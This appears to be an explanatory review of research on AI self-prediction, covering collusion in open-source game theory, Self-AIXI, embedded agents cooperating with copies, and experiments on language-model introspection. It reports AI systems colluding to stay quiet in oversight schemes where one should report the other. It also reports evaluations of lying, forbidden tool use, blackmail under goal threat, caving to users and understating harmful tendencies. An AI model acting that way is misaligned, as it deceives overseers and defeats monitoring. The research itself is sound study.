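Cooperation between AI systems is sometimes unwelcome. In some oversight schemes, one system reports on another's misconduct, but both may do better by their own standards if they agree to keep quiet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* treats such collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma and examines how it depends on what the programs playing the game know about each other.

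Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Then, as long as players don't choose programs at random, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. If two programs were cooperating, either player could switch to a lookalike that defects. The other program would still cooperate, so the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2. Information about a program can support collusion only if it helps to reveal what the program will do.

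The evidence that more information always produces more collusion comes from computations, not from this theorem. The computations used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two that always make the same choice. Each program receives a signal about its opponent's identity, and cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were. The researchers varied this required probability and how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removed.

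When programs required a probability of 80 percent and signals were based on behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and at that level every population reached full cooperation. When programs required a probability of 50 percent, the signal had to remove 14 percent of the uncertainty, or 7 percent if it was based on similarities in their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

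We can infer little about other systems from the exact thresholds, because they depend on the eight programs and on how the researchers constructed the signals. The direction of the effect is a more plausible general warning, but a better signal also changes how programs behave, and the researchers leave open whether cooperation always rises with information. The theorem is probably the safer guide for a designer who wants to prevent collusion, because it identifies what must be hidden and doesn't depend on a particular set of programs.

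### AIXI, an agent that plans without predicting itself

An accurate self-model can also help an agent that no one else observes, by reducing the computation it needs for planning. The standard comparison is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more probability to those with shorter programs, and updates these probabilities as it receives observations and rewards. To choose an action, it examines all possible futures and finds the plan with the highest expected reward. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a million possible futures over ten steps. No computer can carry out the full calculation. *Open Problems in Universal Induction &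 Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

AIXI doesn't need to predict what it will do later, because it plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every step. That assumption is correct for an agent with unlimited computation, but the agent has to repeat the search for the best action each time it acts.

### How Self-AIXI replaces the search

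*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent that learns what it tends to do and uses this knowledge in place of a deep search. Game-playing programs such as MuZero already do something similar. They train a network to predict the moves that their search selects, so that later searches have a better starting point.

Self-AIXI has AIXI's beliefs about the environment, along with a separate set of beliefs about its own policy. It begins with a probability for each of many policies it might be following, and updates these probabilities every time it acts. Averaging over the policies gives a forecast of its later behavior. The agent then calculates, for each action a available after history h:

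Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward if it takes a now and afterward behaves as its self-model predicts

The agent takes the action with the highest Q, which gives less weight to rewards further in the future. It optimizes only its current action, but that action joins the record from which it learns about itself. If the action was better than the self-model predicted, the self-model starts to predict better choices in similar situations, and the agent's next calculation takes this improvement into account.

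Suppose an agent plays rounds of two moves and cares only about the current round. On its first move, it can stop and receive 6, or go on. If it goes on, its second move earns either 10 or 0. The agent thinks it may be following one of two policies, each with probability 0.5:

- The careful policy goes on 80 percent of the time, and then takes the 10.
- The careless policy goes on 20 percent of the time, and then takes the 0.

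Going on would be evidence that the agent is careful, and by Bayes' rule would raise the probability of this to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Going on is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 6, so the agent goes on. On its second move, it compares 10 with 0 and takes the 10. A careless agent would have taken the 0, so the agent is now sure that it is careful, and in the next round it values going on at 10.

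AIXI would have calculated the value of 10 before its first move by examining both moves together. Self-AIXI reaches the same value after one round while optimizing only one action at a time. Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents. Self-prediction did better than search in three environments and equally well in two others.

### An error in the decision rule

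The calculation above updates the agent's beliefs on the action it is considering. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that one formula in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* leaves out this update and weights each policy by its probability before the action.

In the example, that formula makes continuing worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent stops and receives 6. Wyeth and colleagues describe this agent as a kind of causal decision theorist for one step, because it ignores what its current action would reveal about itself. They think the formula was probably a slip, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper. The corrected version follows evidential decision theory.

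The correction changes the agent's choice but doesn't guarantee a better one. Suppose the careless policy were the one that usually goes on. The corrected rule would then value going on at 2, while the uncorrected rule would still value it at 5. In either case, the agent would actually take the 10 on its second move. The corrected rule's forecast is right given the agent's beliefs about itself, but the agent still needs experience to make those beliefs accurate.

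### When experience corrects the self-model

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Self-AIXI's policy may at first have a lower expected reward than the best policy for an agent with the same beliefs about the environment, but the average difference approaches zero as Self-AIXI gains experience.

The result requires that the agent consider both the true environment and its own policy possible. It also requires the policy to be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that if the agent did something it would not normally do, it wouldn't then fall much further short of the best possible performance than usual. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this condition holds except in some exotic cases. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

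Changing one number in the two-move game shows why this condition matters. Suppose stopping now yields 9 and the agent estimates that going on is worth 8, so it stops. Careless agents usually stop, so the agent lowers its estimate to 5 in the next round and 2 in the round after that. It will always stop and receive 9, although it could go on and take 10.

Adding the agent's true policy to the list does not solve this. That policy always stops, but would take the 10 if it reached the second move. Because the policy never goes on, the agent assigns it zero probability when considering going on, and the calculation again depends on the careful and careless policies. The agent can predict its actual behavior perfectly and still be wrong about what it would do after an action it never takes.

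Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions behind the original convergence proof unjustified and suggest adding epsilon-exploration, so that the agent occasionally acts at random. They prove that this version of Self-AIXI eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible, as long as its prior gives some probability to the true environment and to its own true policy. Their proof does not assume that the agent is sensible off-policy.

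Exploration helps because the agent tries every short sequence of actions often enough to learn about it. With two actions and a 10 percent exploration rate, it takes each action at least 5 percent of the time, so it follows any particular sequence of three actions with probability at least 1 in 8,000. As its overall prediction error approaches zero, it cannot keep making large errors about sequences this common. Longer sequences may be much rarer, but discounting makes rewards far in the future almost irrelevant. In the two-move game, the agent would sometimes go on at random and usually see itself take the 10.

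However, the agent never stops making random choices, so its performance can only come close to the best. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still possible given its history. An agent that explores a dangerous action and loses most of what it could have gained can still satisfy the guarantee by doing well with what remains. Catt and colleagues, who only wanted their agent to match AIXI, cite a result that agents meeting certain stricter standards of eventual optimality are also certain to die.

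Kim and Lee's proof is for a different agent, AIQI, which has no explicit model of its environment. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. That reward depends on how AIQI will behave, so it is also predicting something about itself. AIXI models the world in enormous detail but doesn't have to predict its own choices. The comparison suggests that limited self-prediction can replace a good deal of explicit planning, although AIQI, like AIXI, needs unlimited computation.

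### The grain-of-truth condition

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what is true. The probability can be tiny, but if it is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. If an agent's prior contains a grain of truth and the agent follows Bayes' rule, its predictions converge to accurate ones as it observes more, even if its environment keeps changing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain-of-truth condition in 1993, in work on repeated games.

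The condition is much harder to meet when the truth includes the agent itself, because the agent's behavior depends on its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues describe the resulting loop for two players. Each player starts with a list of strategies the other might use and works out a best response to that list. If the second player's list lacks the first player's response, we can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs, so its new best response may be missing from the first player's list. Adding that strategy may change the first player's response in turn, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to itself, which is a fixed point among sets of strategies.

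AIXI does not meet the condition in a world that contains another AIXI. It considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can carry out all of AIXI's calculations. Its predictions about the other agent are therefore not guaranteed to become accurate.

Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to find a list that works. This idealized device can answer questions even about programs that consult it, because it answers randomly when a definite answer would make itself false. Their list contains every strategy that an ordinary program could follow, and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the strategies on the list. They prove that players who know the rules of a repeated game and choose the best response to such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The players do not have to know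 each other's strategies in advance.

If the players don't know the game, or even that there are other players, they need to explore. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They prove that these agents also approach an equilibrium in any game that a program could run.

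Earlier theorems appeared to show that no useful list could exist. One of them assumed, roughly, that for any randomizing strategy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic strategy that always chooses an action the randomizer might have taken. The new list violates this assumption by including a strategy that, on turn t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore disagrees with this strategy on some turn. Lloyd used a similar contrary decider to show that self-prediction has no general shortcut, but here the contrary strategy helps make consistent predictions possible.

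The same construction fills one gap in the proof for Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered, but did not give an interesting set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues give one, provided that the agent can break ties at random. Their result does not show that the agent is sensible off-policy, so that second gap in the original convergence proof remains.

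A suitable reflective oracle is "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But there may never be a way to tell that the current guess is final, so an agent with a deadline could not rely on it. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that different players share one oracle. They consider the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that uses the oracle to model both itself and its environment.

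### When beliefs about oneself are also beliefs about others

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions, and about its environment only from its observations. It could therefore discover that it is very cooperative without becoming any more confident that a copy of it will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation with an embedded agent that has beliefs about whole universes, including its own behavior and other agents. Every action and observation can change its beliefs about any part of the universe.

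Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. It gives probability 0.6 to a universe in which the other player uses the same decision procedure and so makes the same choice. It gives the remaining 0.4 to a universe in which the other player is unrelated and cooperates half the time. In both universes, the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so its choice does not change these probabilities.

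- If it cooperates, it expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × -1) = 1.4.
- If it defects, it expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.6.

The agent cooperates, and would whenever it considered the other player more than one-third likely to be its copy. Self-AIXI would give the other player the same probability of cooperating whichever action it was considering. It would expect to gain 1 by defecting, so it would defect.

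Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent has good reason to expect other agents to resemble it. If simpler universes have a higher prior probability, two similar agents are more likely than two unrelated ones, because a program can describe one agent and reuse the description for the other. Suppose each agent takes 100 bits to describe separately, but a copy takes only 10 extra bits. The universe with the copy then needs 90 fewer bits. Under the usual prior, in which each extra bit halves the probability, that universe is 2^90 times as likely before the agent observes anything. The agent can still learn from later observations that the other player is different. Real AI systems may also resemble each other because they come from the same base model or learned similar solutions to the same task.

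The researchers prove that agents of this kind come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their priors contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. These agents can cooperate without reading each other's code or expecting to meet again. A designer who wants to prevent collusion therefore can't rely only on keeping the agents' code secret.

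Decision theorists disagree about whether this cooperation is rational. The embedded agent treats its own action as evidence about what the other player will do. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent's action doesn't affect the other player's choice, so the agent should defect and gain 1. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models learn conditional probabilities of this kind. Their theorem assumes this approach, so it doesn't settle which theory is right.

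A "subjective" equilibrium may also rest on an untested belief. An agent may cooperate because it believes that others would defect if it did, and if it never defects, it may never find out whether this is true. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on the real similarities between them, which gives a stronger reason to trust their cooperation.

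Their framework also includes agents that plan more than one step ahead. Suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead and uses its self-model to estimate what happens afterward. Once the self-model can predict the results of ten-step planning, combining it with ten steps of planning makes the agent act roughly as if it were planning twenty steps ahead. The self-model then learns to predict this better behavior, and the effective length of the plan keeps growing. Under further assumptions, the agent's behavior approaches that of an agent with no planning limit.

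### Whether these agents avoid spurious proofs

The learning agents do not search for proofs about their own code, so Löb's theorem cannot lead them to a spurious proof. They can still form bad expectations about actions they don't take. Meulemans and colleagues require their agent to give every possible history some positive probability, so that it never divides by zero when it considers an action. They call this condition a "grain of uncertainty". One way to satisfy it is to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

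That makes the expected payoff of every action well defined, but not necessarily correct. Suppose an agent facing the two bills gives 99 percent probability to a universe in which it always takes the five and receives $5. It gives the remaining 1 percent to a universe in which its choices and payoffs are random, with an average payoff of $4. When it considers taking the ten, it must rule out the first universe, where it never does so. That leaves only the random universe, so the ten appears to be worth $4 and the agent takes the five. This is much the same mistake made by the agent that thought only a cosmic ray could make it take the ten.

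The agent would choose correctly if it had a broader prior that gave enough probability to universes in which it takes the ten and receives $10. The grain-of-truth condition alone does not ensure this, because it guarantees only that the agent's predictions become accurate for the actions it actually takes. This agent correctly predicts that it will take the five and receive $5.

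## Experiments comparing a language model's self-predictions with an outsider's

Self-AIXI builds its self-model from a record of its own actions, so anyone with the same record could make the same forecasts. Experiments with language models test whether real systems have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same record lacks.

### Why accurate self-prediction is not enough

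A language model can be right about itself without privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A model can correctly predict that its answer to "9 × 4" would have 6 as its second digit, but this takes only arithmetic, and nearly any other model would make the same prediction. GPT-4o can say "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which it could have learned from its training data or its instructions. To show privileged access, experimenters have to give an outsider the same evidence, ask it the same question, and find that it does worse.

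Some apparent self-knowledge fails this test. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures and then judged which setting had produced them. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the finished sentence, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that the models that had written the sentences were no more accurate than the others. The text itself contained the clues, so a correct judgment did not show that a model had access to its own temperature setting.

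Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in a test that seemed to require access to a model's internals. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations (the numbers passing through the network) they produced in a model. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that used only the unprocessed input, and these did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

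### Models that predict their own next answer

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own short answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that sees "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and has to name the next country might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same model what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The correct prediction was "o". They also asked models whether their answer to a prompt would be an even number, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. A model can't succeed at these questions by ignoring the hypothetical wording and answering the inner prompt. The models also had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

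Before finetuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore finetuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B, training each model further on 30,000 questions about its own behavior. The questions came from six sets of tasks, and the researchers tested the models on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

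For each model, they also trained outsiders, which were different models that learned from the same number and mix of examples about the first model. Self-prediction training had slightly changed the first model's behavior, so the outsiders learned from its behavior after the change, which should have given them a small advantage.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Outsider | Accuracy of the outsider's predictions |
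|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 70B | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not help the outsider much either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, however, beat outsiders at predicting itself by only 0.8 percentage points.

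The trained models were also better calibrated. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should give a 70 percent probability to "a" as the second character. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, so they contained no information about such probabilities. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behavior cut its average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the outsider's error was 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

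Binder and colleagues then changed the behavior of a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself. They finetuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. If the model had only memorized a description of its old behavior, its predictions should have matched that behavior better.

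The researchers suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute that it would continue with "Fuji", and then extract the second letter, "u". This would explain why predictions failed when the relevant part of the answer came later. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they had difficulty predicting even the third word of an answer. Training models to predict themselves also did not consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge or their ability to coordinate with copies of the same model.

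Self-simulation would make this privileged access real but fairly unremarkable, since the model would have an advantage because it can run its own decision procedure, while the outsider has a different one. A developer who can run the model on the actual prompt would learn nothing more from its forecast. Singh and colleagues add that a model could simulate its answer without representing anything about its own internal states, so they do not count the result as introspection in the strong sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that models predict themselves better than others do because they can use their own learned abstractions, but that the experiments don't show that they are aware of how they process information.

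### Comparing a model with its near twins

A model could predict itself better than an outsider can simply because it resembles itself more than the outsider does. Suppose two models judge sentences by the general sense of English each acquired in training. The first model's stated opinions will probably match its own word probabilities better than the second model's opinions do, even if it never uses those probabilities to form them. To rule out this explanation, researchers need an outsider that is almost identical to the model it predicts.

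Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built their experiments around this control. They used 21 open models from several families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. None was specifically trained to predict itself.

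The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, or two possible next words, by computing the probabilities it assigned to them and by separately asking it which was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

One experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical correctness. The main analysis covered the 294 pairs left after the researchers removed those on which nearly all the models agreed. The other experiment used four sets of 1,000 word choices, taken from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings had no correct continuation, so shared knowledge of English could not make all the models agree.

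In both experiments, a model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. After accounting for this similarity, the researchers found no further advantage for a model predicting itself. In several comparisons, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than similarity alone would predict. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

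The test was weak for models that differed only in their random starting numbers, because they assigned almost the same probabilities and privileged access could have given little advantage. But the researchers also found no advantage over less closely related models, whose probabilities differed more, so the result is good evidence that these models did not use their own word probabilities when asked about language. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do so.

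They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because Binder's team finetuned their models and did not explicitly control for similarity between them. GPT-4 predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though both models come from OpenAI. However, the experiment did not measure how similar the two models are.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence that similarity between the explaining model and the explained model matters. The researchers trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and an AI judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger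 Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between its internal representations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

These results make it unclear who counts as an outsider. An exact copy of a model would always predict it as well as the model predicts itself, and close relatives seem to share much of the same advantage. These relatives share parts of the model's decision procedure, so they have more information than the record of its behavior. The model may still have useful information about itself, but their success means that this information isn't exclusive to it.

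### Predicting rates across many situations

Developers usually want to know how often a model would behave in a certain way, which a forecast of one short answer cannot tell them. Blandfort and Pawar tested such rates in nine evaluations:

- discrimination in decisions such as loans and parole
- abandoning a correct answer when a user objects
- accuracy on exam questions
- choosing an answer believed to be wrong because it earns more points
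- lying under pressure
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules at a customer's request
- handing airline customers over to a human agent
- serious misconduct, such as blackmail, when the model's goals are under threat

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning, and six small or medium-sized models. They counted these as twelve models.

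Each evaluation had many conditions, such as different exam subjects, and the main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model abandons correct answers 10 percent of the time in history, 30 percent in law and 50 percent in physics. If it predicts 0, 10 and 20 percent, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the predictions are too low by an average of 20 points. If it predicts 0 for every subject, it gets no credit for ordering them. Blandfort and Pawar measured errors in the overall level separately. They chose the wording of their questions on one part of the data and calculated these averages on another:

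| Information provided | Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | 0.28 |
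| Exact test items | The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| No questions to any model | Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so the two questions predicted behavior about equally well. The outside analyst's advantage when reading the same record is less likely to be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers about themselves correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25) as with their own (0.27), so the answers seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

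This finding would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to each model to know. They did behave nearly alike on exam accuracy, where only about 4 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. That share was highest on the airline tasks, at about 97 percent. But a model predicting its behavior on those tasks saw only the start of a long interaction, so its poor predictions may reflect how hard it is to foresee the rest.

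Discrimination is probably the best test, because models differed widely and the items contained all the information required to answer them. The correlation was 0.26 both for questions about the model itself and for questions about AI agents in general, and 0.29 for other models' answers about themselves.

After Blandfort and Pawar statistically removed what other models' behavior could predict, a model's item-by-item answers about itself still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behavior. The correlation came mainly from items about discrimination and giving in to users. This is a small sign of self-knowledge but not proof, because the correlation could come from the model reading the items well in a way that the other models' behavior did not capture.

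Newer and larger models showed no improvement specific to predicting themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing them, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller models 0.32 when they predicted their own behavior given the exact items. The frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves.

### How the word "you" changes the answer

Models consistently made more favorable predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions for "you" were 15 percentage points lower when the model worked from a description and 9 points lower when it saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, predictions for "you" were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but it agrees with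 their advance prediction that models would understate the harmful rates.

They also checked whether the wording around the question was responsible. In a separate test with the six smaller models, they changed only the subject of the final question and left the description the same. Exactly zero was the answer 72 percent of the time when the question was about "you", compared with 49 percent when it was about AI agents in general. A model would often reply that it "would not" do such a thing itself, but when asked about a typical assistant, the same model might reason that assistants give a lot of weight to a user's confidence and predict that the assistant would give in every time.

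The model states a policy, although the researchers wanted a frequency, much as the guesthouse guest hears "do you expect to order toast?" as a question about whether to order it. A sincerely stated policy can still be a poor forecast, as it is for someone who has kept only 30 percent of her exercise resolutions.

Models may also have accurate information about their harmful tendencies but avoid reporting it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique that makes admissions deniable. A model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compare its counts for lists with and without the harmful one. The technique revealed no hidden self-knowledge in the six smaller models, where the average correlation was 0.00. Forcing models to choose between two situations did recover some information where they otherwise denied everything, so a reluctance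 to report harmful rates explains part of the failure.

### When training moves the target

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models, using records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict how strongly they favored answering "yes". For example, a model has a gap of 20 points if it endorses a behavior 70 percent of the time when "yes" expresses the endorsement, but only 50 percent when "no" does. Models differ much more in these gaps than in how often they agree overall, so a general theory of AI assistants gives little help in predicting them.

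Finetuning raised the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its own gaps from 0.46 to 0.93 on categories of question that were not in the training data. But the training also shifted the gaps, by 0.27 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B, so measurements made before training no longer described the trained model exactly. To reach a fixed point, researchers would have to measure the new behavior, train on it, and repeat until the behavior stopped changing, which Gemma's nearly did after one round.

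The shift can also make improvements in self-knowledge look larger than they are. After Llama was trained on its own rates, its self-reports about discrimination improved by 0.22. But predictions of Llama based on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect knowledge specific to Llama. For Gemma, the same subtraction left 0.29 of a 0.41 improvement. Neither model improved consistently across the other evaluations.

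A model's self-description can change along with its behavior, though. The self-predictions of Binder and colleagues' altered GPT-4o mostly followed its new behavior, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations. Models trained to reproduce explanations of an earlier version's behavior gave explanations that fitted their own current behavior better than the earlier version's. Changes in behavior during training are a reason to measure a model again afterward, but they don't show that training for self-knowledge must fail.

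### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had to predict. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' style of training with 30,000 questions about single responses. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new categories of these questions rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

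Self-simulation is a plausible explanation. A model processing a prompt computes something about its next answer, and training may only need to teach it to report a property of that answer. But to find out how often it abandons correct answers about law, it would have to simulate many conversations and average the results. Similarly, Ana can find out what she will do tonight by deciding, but she needs the diary to find out how often she does something over a year. Blandfort and Pawar present this explanation as a hypothesis and propose testing whether models predict better when they first write out an answer and then judge it.

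Training also matters, but it isn't always enough to give a model an advantage over outsiders, nor is it always needed. In *Would this change your answer?*, outsiders trained on the same data predicted a model's responses to edited prompts as well as the model did. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage without special training. Its tasks included predicting a particular word of a coming answer and identifying which of several paraphrased questions had produced a response. Averaged across models and tasks, self-predictions were better than other models' predictions, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.021). Unlike Song and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, so the advantage may come from each model resembling itself more closely than other models do.

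The choice of outsider can also determine the result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps observers predict its answers to similar questions. They compared it with an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. An explanation that raises observers' accuracy from 70 to 80 percent removes a third of their errors. By this measure, models' own explanations removed 30 to 36 percent of errors, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the other models' explanations.

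The models predicted their own behavior better than outsiders from other model families did, but Mayne and colleagues did not compare them with closely related models. Some of the models also had access to their own written reasoning, which the outsiders did not. The advantage was smallest, but still present, for the Gemma models, which don't produce such reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar used stronger baselines than a single trained outsider: the measured behavior of many other models, and answers to the same question about AI agents in general. Without these controls, many of their positive correlations would have looked like self-knowledge. However, the baselines do not refute Binder and colleagues' result, because they concern rates of behavior, and an average over other models may poorly predict the second letter of one model's answer.

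### What a null result can show

A self-prediction can fail because the model lacks the information, misunderstood the question, withheld what it knew, or behaved differently during the evaluation than it normally would. Blandfort and Pawar list eight places where a prediction can go wrong and check which ones their controls exclude. Models gave similar answers when asked repeatedly, so random variation does not explain the weak results. The researchers also discarded measurements that were too noisy to predict. In evaluations with short exchanges, the models saw the exact items, so they could not have had the wrong situations in mind.

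The controls don't distinguish a model that doesn't know how it will behave from one that consistently misreports it, because both can produce the same transcript. They also can't detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better than usual because it recognizes a test, a correct prediction of its usual behavior will be counted as an error. Several frontier models never misbehaved in some evaluations. That may have been their normal behavior or a response to the test, but either way there was no variation to predict.

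Self-knowledge may also appear only in larger models or later in training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as picking a washing machine according to hidden preferences about noise and price. After 1,000 training steps, its choices followed those preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones its choices revealed. By step 3,000, the correlation for its descriptions had risen to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to describe preferences. Of the six model sizes they tried in the main series, only the largest developed this ability.

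Even strong evidence that an outsider predicts a model's behavior as well as the model does wouldn't show that the model lacks a self-model. Both may predict well, and an agent like Self-AIXI can plan with an accurate self-model even if others could make the same forecasts. Equal accuracy matters more to people who ask a model about itself because they have no other evidence about it. Based on Blandfort and Pawar's results, they would learn at least as much by asking how AI agents in general behave, and the answer would be less flattering.

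## Experiments that train language models to predict and explain themselves

A model's account of its own behavior can be useful as long as it is accurate, even if an outsider could have given the same account. Most of the experiments by Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how well models answer questions about what they do, and whether training improves the answers, without testing for privileged access.

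### Finding the right answers by running the model

For example, to find out whether an extra sentence in a prompt changes a model's answer, the researchers run the model on the original and edited prompts and compare the most common answer to each. In a separate conversation, they show the model both prompts and ask whether its answer would differ. To limit costs, they ran each prompt only once when they compared 18 models, so some of the labels for whether an answer changed may be due to chance.

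The prompts come from four collections, on school mathematics, programming, unsafe requests and social bias. There are nine tasks:

| Task | What the model has to say |
|---|---|
| Flip decision | Whether an edit would change its answer |
| Flip rate | How likely the edit is to change its answer |
| Output prediction | What its full output would be |
| Self-accuracy | How likely it is to answer correctly |
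| Confidence recall | What confidence it reported when it answered earlier |
| Edit choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer |
| Part choice | Which of three parts of the prompt matters most, judged by removing each |
| Edit proposal | A small edit that would change its answer |
| Feature rate | How often its output would have some feature, such as a loop in its code |

### The skill score

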